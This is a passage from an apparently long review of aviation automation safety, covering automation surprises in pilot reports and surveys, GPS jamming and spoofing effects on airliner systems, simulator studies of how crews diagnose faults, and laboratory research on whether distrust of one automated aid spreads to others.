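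In 46% of the accidents, 60% of the major incidents and 38% of the safety reports, the automation behaved in a way that the pilots did not expect or could not explain. The first two percentages represent 12 events each, so one event more or less would change them by four or five points. Authorities also chose to investigate many of the major incidents because something unusual had failed, which would make puzzling automation more common in that group.

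Of the four sets, only the observed flights can give a rate, because the observers also recorded uneventful flights. They noted an aircraft malfunction on about 20% of flights, including defects the crew knew about before departure. The figure is therefore not the rate of new failures in flight, but it shows that airline crews routinely deal with faulty equipment. Malfunctions were a factor in only 15% of the accidents.

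The working group also looked at which problems tended to appear in the same report. Difficulty assessing the failure was the only problem strongly associated with malfunctions in the accidents, major incidents and safety reports alike. In the safety reports, malfunctions were also associated with unexplained automation behaviour. The group warned that a failed pitot, static or angle-of-attack sensor can produce a cascade of unpredictable indications. Airlines told the group that some training did not prepare pilots for partial failures. These findings are good evidence that crews find fault isolation hard, because they come from three sets of reports with different biases, but they do not show how often crews get it wrong.

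The reviewers found overconfidence in automation in about 27% of the accidents and 19% of the safety reports, and a lack of confidence in about 4% and 6%, respectively. Hindsight may explain part of the difference, because almost any reliance on automation looks excessive once people know it failed.

Trends in the safety reports also need careful interpretation, because a change in procedure at two airports altered the national figures without any change in the aircraft. Almost 60% of the 734 reports involved a sideways deviation from the planned route, and many of these came from a few months around the end of 2005. The group connected the peak with new satellite-based departure routes at Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth. The number of reports fell once the airports stopped using the routes.

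### The survey of Dutch pilots

A survey can reach pilots whose surprises were too minor to report. In *Models of Automation Surprise*, De Boer and Dekker (2017) used 200 questionnaires from pilots recruited through the Dutch pilots' union, pilots' websites and pre-flight briefings. Just over half were captains, and the median flying experience was 7,500 hours. The questionnaire asked about the last time the pilot had exclaimed something like "What is it doing now?", and 180 pilots described an event.

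Pilots had an estimated three or so surprises each per year, or roughly one in every 110 flights at the median of 28 flights a month. About 90% of the events did not put the aircraft into an undesired state, and only one caused damage. One pilot described an aircraft that turned back towards the start of an approach after the crew had reprogrammed it, and said the turn was briefly surprising even though the reason was clear. De Boer and Dekker expected each pilot to have an event serious enough to report roughly once every three years.

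Few automation surprises seem to reach a reporting system. At the Dutch rate, 10,000 pilots would have about 30,000 surprises a year, or at least 15,000 separate events even if both pilots counted each one. US airlines employ several times that many pilots, but Trippe and Mauro's search found 234 reports. The Dutch estimate is uncertain, because pilots who had a surprise to describe may have been more willing to answer, and few people can remember accurately how many minor surprises they had in a year.

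#### Two explanations of surprise

De Boer and Dekker wanted to know which of two theories fitted the answers better. Parasuraman and Manzey proposed in 2010 that people who rarely see automation fail come to trust it too much and stop checking it properly, which would make complacency the cause of surprise. Rankin, Woltjer and Field proposed in 2016 that pilots interpret what they see through their current understanding of the situation, and revise that understanding only when the mismatch grows large enough. Surprise would then come from gaps in knowledge and a confusing situation.

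The survey compared the two on three points:

- **Trust afterwards.** Parasuraman and Manzey held that even one failure may reduce trust considerably. In the survey, 59% of the pilots said that their trust had not changed, and 9% reported a reduction in the upper half of the scale.
- **Discovery.** De Boer and Dekker reasoned that a complacent pilot would need an alert or a colleague to point out the problem. But 89% of the pilots said they had noticed it themselves, against 7% who credited an alert and 5% a colleague.
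- **Cause.** Pilots could give several reasons. They named a system malfunction in 63% of the events, a wrong manual input in 24% and a lack of system knowledge in 19%. Too much trust came up 38 times and poor awareness of the situation 25 times.

The evidence is weaker than De Boer and Dekker suggested when they concluded that all three results favoured the second theory. Their statistical tests compared the answers with an even spread across all the options, which neither theory predicts. Pilots may also prefer to remember that they caught a problem themselves. None of the Dutch pilots credited a controller with catching the problem, whereas controllers were first or equal first to do so in a fifth of the US reports.

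The comparison of causes also mixes two denominators. De Boer and Dekker gave the 63% as a share of the 180 events, but the 12% for too much trust and the 8% for poor awareness as shares of all 315 reasons. As shares of events, those two figures are 21% and 14%. If the 19% for lack of knowledge is also a share of events, slightly more pilots blamed too much trust than lack of knowledge. In a separate question about surprises in general, however, lack of knowledge scored slightly higher than too much trust, at 3.1 against 2.9 on a six-point scale.

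The result about trust has limited relevance to a partly faulty aircraft. The question was about trust in "the system", so a pilot who had stopped believing one display but still relied on everything else had no way to report that.

#### What pilots mean by a malfunction

De Boer and Dekker pointed out that the 63% who named a malfunction could have meant a broken part, a design that did not do what its makers intended, or automation that worked as designed but not as the pilot expected. The figure therefore does not establish how often surprise involves a real fault. Because certified aircraft systems are very reliable, De Boer and Dekker thought the third meaning was the most common, and they counted the 63% as further support for the theory based on pilots' understanding.

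That reading is plausible, and it fits the lower figure for equipment triggers in the US reports. But no one inspected the equipment in either study. An argument from reliability also assumes an answer to part of what the survey might have measured, because a brief sensor error can leave no trace for maintenance staff to find. Based on the two studies, the share of surprises that involve a real fault could be anywhere from a small minority to more than half, though pilots' own errors and misunderstandings probably account for the larger part.

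### False positions from satellite navigation

Many crews now face faults caused by interference with satellite navigation, which can occur when no part is broken and no one has misunderstood the system. A GPS receiver calculates its position and the time from signals sent by satellites more than 20,000 kilometres away. The signals are so faint on arrival that a transmitter on the ground can overpower them. Jamming masks them with noise, and the receiver loses its position. Spoofing imitates them, and the receiver may calculate a wrong position or time and pass it on as valid.

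Jamming is usually easier to recognise than spoofing, because the position disappears. Spoofing produces false data, and a second receiver on the same aircraft gives little protection because it picks up the same false signal. Spoofing is therefore a common-cause failure, like ice blocking two pitot tubes at once.

The false values then spread. Franklin (2026), in *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing*, a post for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), lists flight management, terrain warning and surveillance among the functions that depend on satellite navigation. Hunt (2026), in *How electronic warfare is sowing confusion in cockpits*, adds clocks, weather radar and passenger Wi-Fi. The main routes are these:

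- **Navigation.** The aircraft's symbol on the map can jump miles from its real track. If the flight management computer accepts the false position, an autopilot following the planned route will steer the aircraft away from it.
- **Terrain warnings.** The warning system compares the aircraft's position and height with a stored map of the ground, and may order the crew to pull up when they are at a safe height. No mountain reaches 35,000 feet, so a warning there implies that a false height has reached the system as well as a false position.
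- **Clocks.** A false time can pass from the receiver to the aircraft's clock, and from there to equipment that puts a time on its messages, such as the text link with controllers.
- **Surveillance.** Many aircraft broadcast their GPS position, so a controller may see the aircraft in the wrong place. Conventional radar still measures its position independently.

#### How common the interference is

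Airlines record GPS losses automatically, which avoids some of the problems of voluntary reports. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, publishes the rate of these losses from its members' flight data. The Latvian air traffic service counts cases in its airspace, according to bb.lv's *В Латвии сообщили о сотнях GPS-помех в небе* (2026).

| Year | GPS losses per 1,000 flights (IATA) | Interference cases in Latvia (bb.lv) |
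|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28.1 | not given |
| 2022 | 30.9 | 26 |
| 2023 | 39.9 | 342 |
| 2024 | 56.1 | 820 |
| 2025 | 57.1 (provisional) | 1,276 |

Latvia recorded 379 cases of interference in the first four months of 2026, 5% fewer than a year earlier. Finland had 421 in January and February, after 1,704 in all of 2025, according to Mondo's *Mape postaju čista fikcija* (2026). Benoit Figuet, whose company tracks interference, said it affected around 900 flights a day (Hunt, April 2026). Interference also occurs far from any war. On 9 November 2026, suspected jamming affected dozens of aircraft over and around the Netherlands (Noëth, 2026, *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*).

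IATA's loss rate can miss spoofing, because a receiver that accepts an imitation signal may not register a loss. For spoofing, IATA relies on incident reports, which are erratic. Nigerian NewsDirect (2025) quoted IATA's director general as saying that spoofing incidents rose by 500% from 2023 to 2024. Engineering News' *IATA highlights current significant threats to civil aviation* gives a rise of 193% from 2023 to 2025. If both figures were right and measured the same thing, spoofing would have fallen by about half in 2025, a year in which the rate of GPS losses rose slightly. A change in who reported incidents, or in what counted as spoofing, is at least as likely an explanation for the difference.

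Compulsory reporting does not make countries' figures comparable either. India, which has required airlines to report interference since November 2023, counted 1,951 cases in two years, according to GPS World's *IATA sounds alarm over rising GNSS interference*. Latvia, a far smaller country, counted 2,096 in 2024 and 2025. Its proximity to Russia probably explains much of that, but the two countries may also count differently. Small position errors may also go unnoticed, and so unreported, even where reporting is compulsory.

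#### After the interference ends

A crew that flies out of the affected area still has to decide which systems have recovered. When the receiver picks up real satellites again, the map may jump back to the right place. That is evidence that the receiver and the map are working, but the clock may still have the false time, and the terrain computer may have stored a false position or height. Some aircraft also use GPS to correct the slow drift of the inertial position, so the inertial position may contain part of the error even though the crew regards it as an independent fallback.

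Mondo, citing CNN, reports that experts advise resetting all systems after every affected flight to clear corrupted data from the aircraft's memory. This advice implies that the effects can last until landing, but the loss rates and incident counts don't measure how often this happens.

Until then, the crew can compare the map with a ground-based radio beacon and the clock with a wristwatch. The terrain warning is harder to check because it is silent on a normal flight whether it is working, has failed, or is wrongly locating the aircraft over flat ground.

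#### Switching off the terrain warning

One pilot told Hunt that pilots sometimes silence false terrain warnings with an inhibit switch. At cruising altitude this adds almost no risk, because the pressure altimeters, which do not use GPS, show that the aircraft is above every mountain. Near the ground, however, the same warning may be true. The working group credited terrain warning systems and better approach procedures with significantly reducing the risk of flying a working aircraft into the ground.

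Suppose, for illustration, that 999 of every 1,000 terrain warnings in a region are false. A crew that ignored all of them would be right 999 times but might hit a mountain the other time. A crew should therefore still climb unless it has independent evidence of its position and altitude. Hunt reports that Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation, said he fears that pilots who regularly hear such warnings might lose trust in critical safety systems.

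On 25 December 2024, the pilots of an Azerbaijan Airlines flight lost GPS and received "pull up" warnings while trying to land in fog, according to Mondo. The aircraft crashed in Kazakhstan, killing 38 people. GPS interference was not the primary cause of the crash, but it kept the crew from landing at their planned destination.

On many aircraft, the inhibit switch turns off only the warnings that depend on the stored map. The older ground-proximity warnings still work, but they rely on the radio altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below, so they give less notice of steep ground ahead. A crew that uses the switch in cruise therefore has to turn the map-based warnings back on before descending towards high ground, and has to judge then whether the system's position and height data are correct again.

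## Simulator experiments on diagnosis

Pilots' reports rarely establish whether a part was broken, because no one inspects the equipment. In a simulator, the researcher chooses the fault and so knows the right diagnosis. The researcher can also give the same fault to a dozen crews, film them and question them afterwards. The recordings show whether a crew found the cause, settled on a wrong one, or regained control of the aircraft without looking for the cause.

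### Recovering without a diagnosis

*Flight Deck Disturbance Management* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2007) describes an experiment in which 12 airline pilots each flew a one-hour scenario in a simulator. *Beyond Automation Surprises* (Nikolic and Sarter, 2005), a conference paper on the same experiment, identifies the simulated aircraft as a Boeing 747-400. The second pilot in the cockpit was a confederate of the researchers, so no participant had a colleague who happened to be unusually quick or slow to help.

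The scenario contained three situations in which pilots were likely to do the wrong thing or misjudge what was happening. One was an unexpected, difficult instruction to climb, and the other two tested whether the pilots knew which mode the automation was in. These were problems of coordination between pilot and automation, and none required the pilots to find a broken sensor.

Nikolic and Sarter compared each pilot's behaviour with a canonical path, an ideal sequence of steps for coping with the event. If the aircraft were in the wrong mode, for example, the pilot might notice that it is not climbing as instructed, find out which mode is active and why, and then select the right one. The pilots in the study seldom followed the canonical path.

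The pilots often noticed the problem late, partly because of how the automation displayed its behaviour, and the delay made the disturbance worse. A pilot who spots a wrong mode before the aircraft responds can simply select another. Once the aircraft has left its assigned path, the pilot has to correct the path first and has less time to work out what the automation was doing.

The pilots rarely tried to diagnose the problem. Nikolic and Sarter attributed this to time pressure and to gaps in the pilots' knowledge, which the researchers had probed in interviews after the flight. The pilots often used generic, inefficient recovery methods that did not require knowing the cause. They also relied on high levels of automation to deal with the consequences of an error, instead of flying the aircraft by hand. Most of these efforts worked, and overall the pilots completed the scenario successfully.

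Relying on the automation was reasonable because it was working, but a pilot who had not found the cause of the deviation had little basis for knowing that it was. If a false airspeed had caused the same deviation, the autopilot would have kept using the false value during the recovery.

### A fuel leak behind a failed computer

A Dutch experiment made it much harder for pilots to tell whether the automation was to blame. Mohrmann, Lemmers and Stoop (2014), in *Investigating Flight Crew Recovery Capabilities from System Failures*, put ten two-pilot crews, all current Airbus A330 pilots, in a simulator at NLR, the Dutch aerospace laboratory. The simulated flight was about two-thirds of the way through its cruise across the Atlantic to the Caribbean.

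The pre-flight papers listed one of the two computers that manage the A330's fuel as out of service, which the rules permit. They also listed a hydraulic fault that had no consequences and was included only to distract the crew. During the flight, the aircraft lost its automatic fuel management altogether while fuel leaked at 1.5 kilograms per second, or 5.4 tonnes an hour.

The crew could explain anything odd in the fuel system by the computer failure. That explanation was true but incomplete, because the leak was a second fault. Reiter's preference for diagnoses with a single faulty part would have favoured the wrong answer. The scenario resembles Air Transat flight 236, an A330 that leaked fuel over the Atlantic in 2001, ran out, and glided to the Azores. Mohrmann and colleagues name the flight among the accidents that show the problem they were studying.

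Every session followed the same script until the crew had enough information to decide to divert, even if they had not found the cause. The researchers measured performance from that point. They ended each session after 50 to 75 minutes, when the crew had largely finished looking for the cause and had announced where they would land. They then calculated the rest of the flight from the crew's stated plan and Airbus performance data.

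| Measure | Best crew | Median | Worst crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel left on arrival | 4,470 kg | 3,171 kg | 500 kg short |
| Share of the fuel exposed to the leak that was lost | 41% | 66% | 94% |
| Fuel burned per nautical mile | 7.6 kg | 10.6 kg | 13.7 kg |
| Distance flown beyond the minimum | 6% | 33% | 49% |

Seven of the crews would have landed with more than 2.5 tonnes of fuel. Two would have had 400 to 500 kilograms left, enough for about 40 to 50 nautical miles at the median consumption rate, and one would have run out before landing. In a real flight, these three crews might still have changed their plans as the fuel fell.

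A crew could limit the extra distance by diverting promptly, whatever the cause. Limiting the leak was harder without some idea of where the fuel was going. A crew that stabilised the situation before diagnosing it, as Bainbridge recommended, would therefore have protected only some of the fuel.

Mohrmann and colleagues found that crews who did well tended to understand how a fuel system works, even if only in general terms. They read through a checklist before starting it, knew its limits, and assumed the worst case. They also predicted how the system should respond to an action and checked the prediction against other sources of information.

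Weaker crews reset the computers repeatedly, waited for further warnings, or assumed that a computer was always at fault. Some settled on a wrong diagnosis and stuck to it. Others followed one procedure after another, believing this would solve the problem, but each procedure changed the fuel system's setup and made the original fault harder to recognise. Bainbridge described the same difficulty in a clumsy operator who can't tell a fault from the effects of their own actions.

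The differences in fuel are large and easy to measure, but the explanation for them is less certain. The researchers ranked the crews on each measure, looked at how behaviour changed from one rank to the next, and inferred that these changes had caused the differences in performance. They did this for 24 categories of behaviour with only ten crews, so some of the apparent links could easily be due to chance. They classified the behaviour without consulting the performance figures, which reduces the risk of bias, but the observer had sat in the cockpit and would have had some idea of how each crew was doing.

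Pilots' questionnaire answers about their attitudes to automation, including trust, showed no significant relation to performance. The study also found no direct link between performance and rank or experience, although pilots with less time on the A330 more often followed checklists without question. Workload ratings accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in the extra distance flown. Mohrmann and colleagues considered that relation too imprecise to correct for, and with only ten crews it could be due to chance. It could also mean that some crews flew further because they were busier, regardless of their attitudes to automation.

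### Several failures at once

The fuel study ran alongside Man4Gen, a European project on how crews of highly automated airliners handle unexpected events. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues analysed two Man4Gen experiments, both run in the same NLR simulator. In each, three industry experts scored the crews against a list of desired actions and decisions.

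#### A bird strike on a Boeing 747

In the first experiment, 12 crews each had to abandon a landing when the wind shifted. As they climbed away, the autopilot stopped following the selected heading. Birds then struck the aircraft. One engine failed and two others surged, meaning the airflow through them repeatedly broke down. The surging stopped only if the crew reduced thrust on the damaged engines.

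Three crews had already switched off the autopilot, and the others discovered the heading fault fairly quickly. Two of the crews that Woltjer and colleagues examined closely disconnected the autopilot and never reconsidered using it, although only its heading control had failed. One of the crews flying by hand later engaged the autopilot to reduce their workload and then checked how well it was working. Crews that gave up the whole autopilot had to hand-fly a 747 with damaged engines, which took attention they could have used elsewhere.

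The engines separated the crews more clearly. Four of the nine crews selected for detailed analysis illustrate the range:

| Crew | Desired engine actions completed | Desired actions on the second approach | How they dealt with the engines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 8 | Evaluated, acted, then evaluated again |
| 11 | 2 of 7 | 6 of 8 | Discussion and action did not match |
| 5 | 2 of 7 | 3 of 8 | Discussed at length but did not act |
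| 12 | 1 of 7 | 1 of 8 | Acted at once with little evaluation |

Crews 5 and 12 failed in opposite ways. Crew 12 also turned back towards the runway too early to have enough time to deal with the engines. Crew 11 handled the engines poorly but then took more time and planned the second landing well.

Woltjer and colleagues sorted what the crews did into four levels: moving the controls, carrying out tasks, planning, and setting goals. The better crews often moved between levels. For example, a crew might reduce thrust, check that the surging had stopped, and then consider whether the remaining thrust would allow another aborted landing. Weaker crews made plans they did not carry out, or noticed something but did not change their plans.

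The study also rated how much control each crew had, from "strategic" (most) to "scrambled" (least), and crews with more control generally had higher expert scores. This is weak evidence about causes because both ratings came from watching the same crews do the same things. A crew that calmly worked through a checklist would tend to do well on both.

According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* on the project, experts rated crews higher when the pilot who was not flying explained more and asked for less information. Explaining may help both pilots, but a pilot who already understands the problem also has more to explain. The two pilots in a cockpit often differed considerably about what was happening, what the risks were and what to do first.

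#### An autothrust fault that was not in the manuals

The second experiment simulated an A330 departing from Amsterdam. About nine minutes after take-off, the oil in one engine began to overheat, and the crew eventually got a warning to shut it down. Lightning then struck the aircraft, causing a fault in the other engine's thrust lever and leaving the autothrust (the Airbus name for the autothrottle) working in some modes but not others. The autothrust fault was invented for the experiment, so no manual described it.

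At the same time, a line of storms was moving towards Amsterdam, and the airport was likely to close soon. Landing there was more convenient for the airline, but the weather was better at other airports. The crew had to decide where to land while they were still unsure what the autothrust would do.

The published results cover nine crews. The four with the highest scores for thinking ahead all landed in Brussels. Of the other five, four landed in Amsterdam, and one tried to land there twice before going to Brussels. In the five minutes after the crews decided to abandon the planned flight, immediate actions made up 24% of the Brussels crews' activities, and planning made up the rest. For the Amsterdam crews, 48% of activities were immediate actions.

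The Brussels crews gathered information about the weather and other airports early and reached a decision sooner. Some of the Amsterdam crews fixated on the engines, the descent and the nearest clouds. They considered other airports only when they were close to Amsterdam, where the bad weather surprised them again. Others chose Amsterdam quickly without considering anywhere else.

The scores exaggerate the difference between the groups, because crews earned one of the six points for not landing in Amsterdam. Without that point, the top four crews scored between 3 and 5 out of 5, and the others scored 2 or 3. A gap remains, but one crew from each group scored 3.

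None of the six items required the crew to identify the autothrust fault. A crew could earn full marks by discussing the weather, checking how the failures would affect the landing, and choosing a suitable airport. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how crews manage a flight with an unexplained fault, but it provides little evidence about which crews could have explained it.

### Startle and surprise

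A lightning strike can both startle and surprise a pilot. Startle is a brief, involuntary reaction to something sudden and intense, such as a flash or bang. The person flinches, their heart speeds up, and their attention jumps to the source. Surprise is a reaction to a mismatch between what a person expects and what they perceive. It can last much longer, because it ends only when the person finds an explanation or stops looking for one. An automation surprise is an event that may cause this second reaction, not the reaction itself.

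Startle and surprise can each occur alone. Lightning may startle a pilot who knows at once what it was, while a slow fuel leak can surprise a crew without startling anyone. The distinction matters for diagnosis because a pilot can let a startle pass before acting, but waiting does not resolve a contradiction between instruments.

In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (2017), Landman and colleagues had twenty airline pilots recover from a simulated stall, once when they expected it and once when they did not. A stall is one kind of upset, which is an unintended and extreme attitude or speed. The pilots had more difficulty following the recommended steps when the stall was unexpected. Because each pilot flew under both conditions, differences in skill between pilots cannot explain the result.

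Those pilots already knew how to recover from a stall and did not have to work out which instrument to trust. The experiment shows that surprise can disrupt even a trained response. Surprise would probably disrupt diagnosis at least as much, since diagnosis demands more thought, but a stall test cannot measure that effect.

According to CORDIS, pilots in the first Man4Gen experiment rated their workload and stress higher and their own awareness lower during the surprising phases. Those phases also contained the hardest tasks, so task difficulty could also have caused the changes. Training may reduce the effect. Field, Boland and colleagues (2018) found in *Startle Effect Management* that a classroom session with simulator coaching was more effective than the classroom alone.

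### One pilot and a plainly announced failure

Aircraft manufacturers have asked EASA to consider letting one pilot fly an airliner in cruise while the other rests. EASA commissioned a study of the idea from Dutch and German aerospace researchers, who ran it in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch published the results in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (April 2025). Nine crews took part, and the captain, or the more senior pilot, was always the one who rested.

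About ten minutes after the captain left the cockpit, one of the aircraft's two hydraulic systems overheated. The remaining pilot had to switch off its pumps, and he called the captain back. When the captain sat down, about three minutes later, the second system began to lose fluid. The aircraft then had to rely on its electrical backup for the flight controls.

People think poorly for a while after waking, so the trial procedure allowed the captain only to watch and listen for the first 15 minutes after the call. The other pilot had to deal with both failures alone.

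#### What the ratings showed

The main measure of workload was a questionnaire in which pilots rated the demands on them from 0 to 10. The median rating for mental demand was 7.9 while the pilot was working alone. It was 3.0 in a second scenario, in which a passenger fell ill but the aircraft had no fault. Two of the nine pilots gave the hydraulic failures the maximum of 10, but two others gave them 0.

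After both pilots had returned to their normal roles, the median mental demand reported by the pilot flying fell only from 7.9 to 6.8. Five of the nine pilots reported less demand, two reported more, and two reported no change. The work had also changed. The pilot first followed the instructions for the failures, and later the crew mostly decided where to land and prepared for the landing.

This makes it hard to say how much of the workload came from being alone. The experiment had no comparison crews who faced the same failures with two pilots available from the start. Six of the nine captains also broke the 15-minute rule, for instance by calculating landing distances, which gave many of the pilots some help when they were meant to have none.

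In another questionnaire, the pilots rated their own awareness of the situation. The median score, out of a possible 70, was 32.8 for the pilots who had been flying alone and 46.9 for the captains who had just returned. Rutten and colleagues took this as a sign that the captains caught up quickly, and most captains said afterwards that the aircraft's status pages had made this easy.

The score may be misleading, however. It adds a pilot's rating of their understanding to the attention they had available, then subtracts the demands of the situation. A captain who only watches faces fewer demands and can therefore score higher than the pilot doing the work, even if the captain knows less. The captains' median fell to 38.6 once they had to take part.

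#### What the recordings showed

The pilots had no trouble with diagnosis, because the aircraft did most of it. Its central display identified the failed systems, listed the actions to take and showed the consequences for the landing. All nine pilots switched off the correct pumps. Every crew also took into account that the first system might be available again for landing.

The crews made their mistakes elsewhere. One pilot accidentally disconnected the autopilot seconds after the first failure, and noticed only because this set off another alert. He blamed his workload. Three crews left the thrust reversers out of their landing calculation, although the failures had not affected them. The resulting distance ruled out all the nearby airports and left London, about an hour further away, although the advice from the aircraft's systems was to land as soon as possible. Rutten and colleagues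 could not establish whether the crews had left out the reversers deliberately to add a safety margin.

The scenario with the ill passenger gave the clearest example of what a pilot loses by working alone. One pilot decided by himself to divert to Lisbon without noticing that the airport had closed. He discovered the error while explaining his decision to the captain. Some pilots partly made up for not having a colleague by reading the instructions aloud and talking themselves through the problem.

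The pilots thought a less clear failure would have been harder, and several gave unreliable airspeed as an example. They added that this was very unlikely on the A350 because it has extra ways to calculate its speed. They also said the hydraulic failures would have been much more demanding on an older Airbus, or if they had lost the autopilot and had to fly by hand.

### How far the experiments tested diagnosis

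| Experiment | What was wrong | What the aircraft showed | Did the pilots find the cause? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikolic and Sarter, 747 | Poor coordination with the automation | Feedback that pilots often noticed late | Rarely |
| Mohrmann and colleagues, A330 | A fuel leak and a computer failure | The computer failure, but no clear sign of where the leak was | Some did not |
| Woltjer and colleagues, 747 | A heading fault and damaged engines | An aircraft that did not turn as selected, and surging engines | They found the heading fault quickly but varied widely on the engines |
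| Woltjer and colleagues, A330 | An undocumented autothrust fault | Autothrust that worked in some modes | The scores for thinking ahead did not depend on it |
| Rutten and colleagues, A350 | Two hydraulic failures | The name of each failure and what to do | The aircraft identified the failures for them |

Pilots found the cause of a fault most reliably when the aircraft identified it or when the effect was easy to see. They had more difficulty when they had to connect several clues themselves. This pattern is only suggestive, because the experiments used different aircraft, pilots and tasks over about two decades. All nine pilots in the single-pilot study handled the hydraulics correctly, but this does not show that pilots would cope with faults that the aircraft cannot identify.

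The experiments show that crews can manage a flight without a full diagnosis. The 747 pilots reached the end of their hour, and the A330 crews who went to Brussels did not need to understand the autothrust. Several real crews in the pitot-icing cases had also managed without a full diagnosis. The fuel leak is the exception, because a crew that never located it could sensibly decide to divert and still lose most of the exposed fuel.

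These experiments support the general point that diagnosis is difficult under time pressure, but they cannot show how often pilots trust the wrong sensor, because none of them made false data the central problem. No crew had to choose between two plausible airspeeds or deal with an autopilot acting on a wrong angle of attack. The fuel scenario came closest, since the crew had to decide whether to blame the computer or look for a real loss of fuel.

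The experiments also involved very few people. Nine pilots switched off the right pumps, and thirteen landings after pitot icing were safe, but numbers this small cannot rule out a fairly common error. Rutten and colleagues said they could identify possible hazards but not estimate their probability. The fuel study found no clear link with experience, but its sample was too small to show that experience is unimportant.

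Pilots in a simulator usually expect something to go wrong. The A350 pilots knew that events would cut the captain's rest short, and the captains spent that rest awake in a briefing room or a coffee bar. Pilots in the fuel study were not told its purpose, but a crew that finds two faults listed in the pre-flight papers may well start looking for a third. Landman's result suggests that such expectations improve performance, so crews on a routine flight would probably notice and handle the same problems less well. A simulator also cannot reproduce the fear of a real emergency, and unfamiliar equipment may slow pilots down.

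These experiments are useful because the researchers know what the fault is, but that knowledge can also distort the scoring. Crews scored against a list of desired actions get credit for doing what the experts had in mind. Woltjer and colleagues acknowledged this and pointed out that such a list records whether a crew did something but not why. A crew with a sound reason for landing quickly in Amsterdam would lose a point that a crew turning towards Brussels for a poor reason would receive. Pilots may also guess that the scenario was designed to have a workable solution, which could encourage them to keep looking for one longer than they would in flight.

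## Laboratory experiments on trust in several aids

Psychologists have studied one part of the crew's problem with much simpler tasks. They give people several automatic aids, make one unreliable and measure how much people still trust the rest. Trust is component-specific if people judge each aid by its own performance, and system-wide if one aid's performance raises or lowers their trust in all of them. A pilot with system-wide trust who noticed one false display might also stop using the displays that were right.

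### Faults in a simulated milk plant

The early experiments used a simulated milk pasteurisation plant, which Jieun Lee (2020) later rebuilt for *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control*. A pump moved raw milk from a vat to a heater, and a valve sorted the heated milk by temperature. Milk between 70 and 85°C went to the output vat, hotter milk went to waste, and cooler milk returned to the start. The operator had to pasteurise as much milk as possible without emptying the first vat. They could type in pump rates or leave the pump to an automatic controller. After each run, the operator rated their trust in the pump by marking a 100-millimetre line.

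In a 1992 experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, the plant had three subsystems that people could run by hand or automatically. One occasionally failed while the other two worked perfectly. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) reports that trust in one subsystem could change while trust in the others stayed the same. Jieun Lee adds that trust was lowest when the fault first appeared and partly recovered while the fault continued.

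John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reported that people deciding whether to use an automatic controller considered both how much they trusted it and how well they could do the job by hand. A model combining trust, self-confidence and each person's general bias accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variation in use. People may therefore stop using a reliable aid without distrusting it. Operators also checked automation more often when they did not trust it, so if distrust spreads to parts that work, they have more to check.

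*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) examined how far distrust spread. When one function of an automatic component behaved badly, operators also lost trust in another function of the same component, but not in an independent component of the same plant or in other systems. Any sign of incompetence lowered trust, even one that did not affect the plant's overall performance.

Distrusting a whole component can be reasonable, because an operator may be unable to tell which of its functions is wrong. In the rebuilt plant, Jieun Lee could make the pump run 10% faster than the operator had asked, or make its display read 10% too high. Suppose an operator asks for 20 litres a second and the display shows 22. The pump may really be delivering 22, or it may be delivering 20 with a faulty display. The operator needs other evidence to tell which, such as how fast the vat is emptying.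 In interviews after Lee's first experiment, nine of the 12 participants said they had noticed errors but could not describe how the control errors differed from the display errors.

The evidence that distrust of one component does not spread to others is weak. Muir and Moray tested six engineering students, all men, and Jieun Lee reports that they found no significant effect for the valve. With six people, a moderate loss of trust in the valve could easily have gone undetected.

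FORRT's database of replications, in its entry *Trust in automation. Part II*, lists the one attempt to repeat the study as failed. That attempt, *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), concerned a different finding, about which beliefs best predict overall trust as people gain experience. Participants in Jieun Lee's experiments rated only the pump, so the experiments could not test whether distrust spread to other components. They did give some support for distrust spreading within a component. In a version with usable data from ten of 12 engineering students, random errors in the pump's display lowered trust in its control as well as in the display. An earlier version, with usable data from nine participants, found no significant effect on either rating.

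### Gauges with automatic advice

Later experiments used tasks closer to aviation and mostly found that distrust did spread to independent aids. In Keller and Rice's *System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (2009), participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for signs of a system failure. Each gauge had an aid that gave advice, which participants could ignore. The aids were 100%, 85% or 75% reliable, depending on the condition.

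Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) report in *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* that people trusted a perfect aid less when the aid beside it was unreliable. They point out that their sample was small and came from one university. A related experiment, Keller and Rice's *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, had 36 participants. With only two gauges, one bad aid was half of the system, so doubting the whole system was not much of an overgeneralization.

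In 2010, Rice and Geels used four gauges, with three perfect aids and one that sometimes missed a failure. In 2013, Geels-Blair, Rice and Schwark used eight gauges and a larger sample, and one aid was either 70% or 100% reliable. Rice and colleagues report that distrust spread beyond the bad aid in both studies, so the spread did not depend on the bad aid being a large part of the system.

The eight-gauge study also compared false alarms, in which the aid reported a failure that had not happened, with misses, in which it failed to report a real one. False alarms from one aid reduced trust in the others more than misses did, perhaps because a false alarm interrupts people, whereas they may never notice a miss. Airliner crews face repeated false alarms when GPS interference triggers false terrain warnings.

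Lopez and colleagues count any influence of one aid on another as system-wide trust, whether a person agrees with a reliable aid slightly less often or abandons it. The term can make the effect sound larger than it was. In the gauge studies, people lost less trust in the reliable aids than in the unreliable one, so they distinguished between them to some extent.

Rice and colleagues also ran two online surveys. In the first, 94 Americans imagined either a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake or the same flight without the fault. Those who read about the fault gave lower trust ratings to the masks and to the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and video screens. In the second, 120 people read about a rental car, and a false low-fuel warning lowered their trust in other devices such as the cruise control and brakes.

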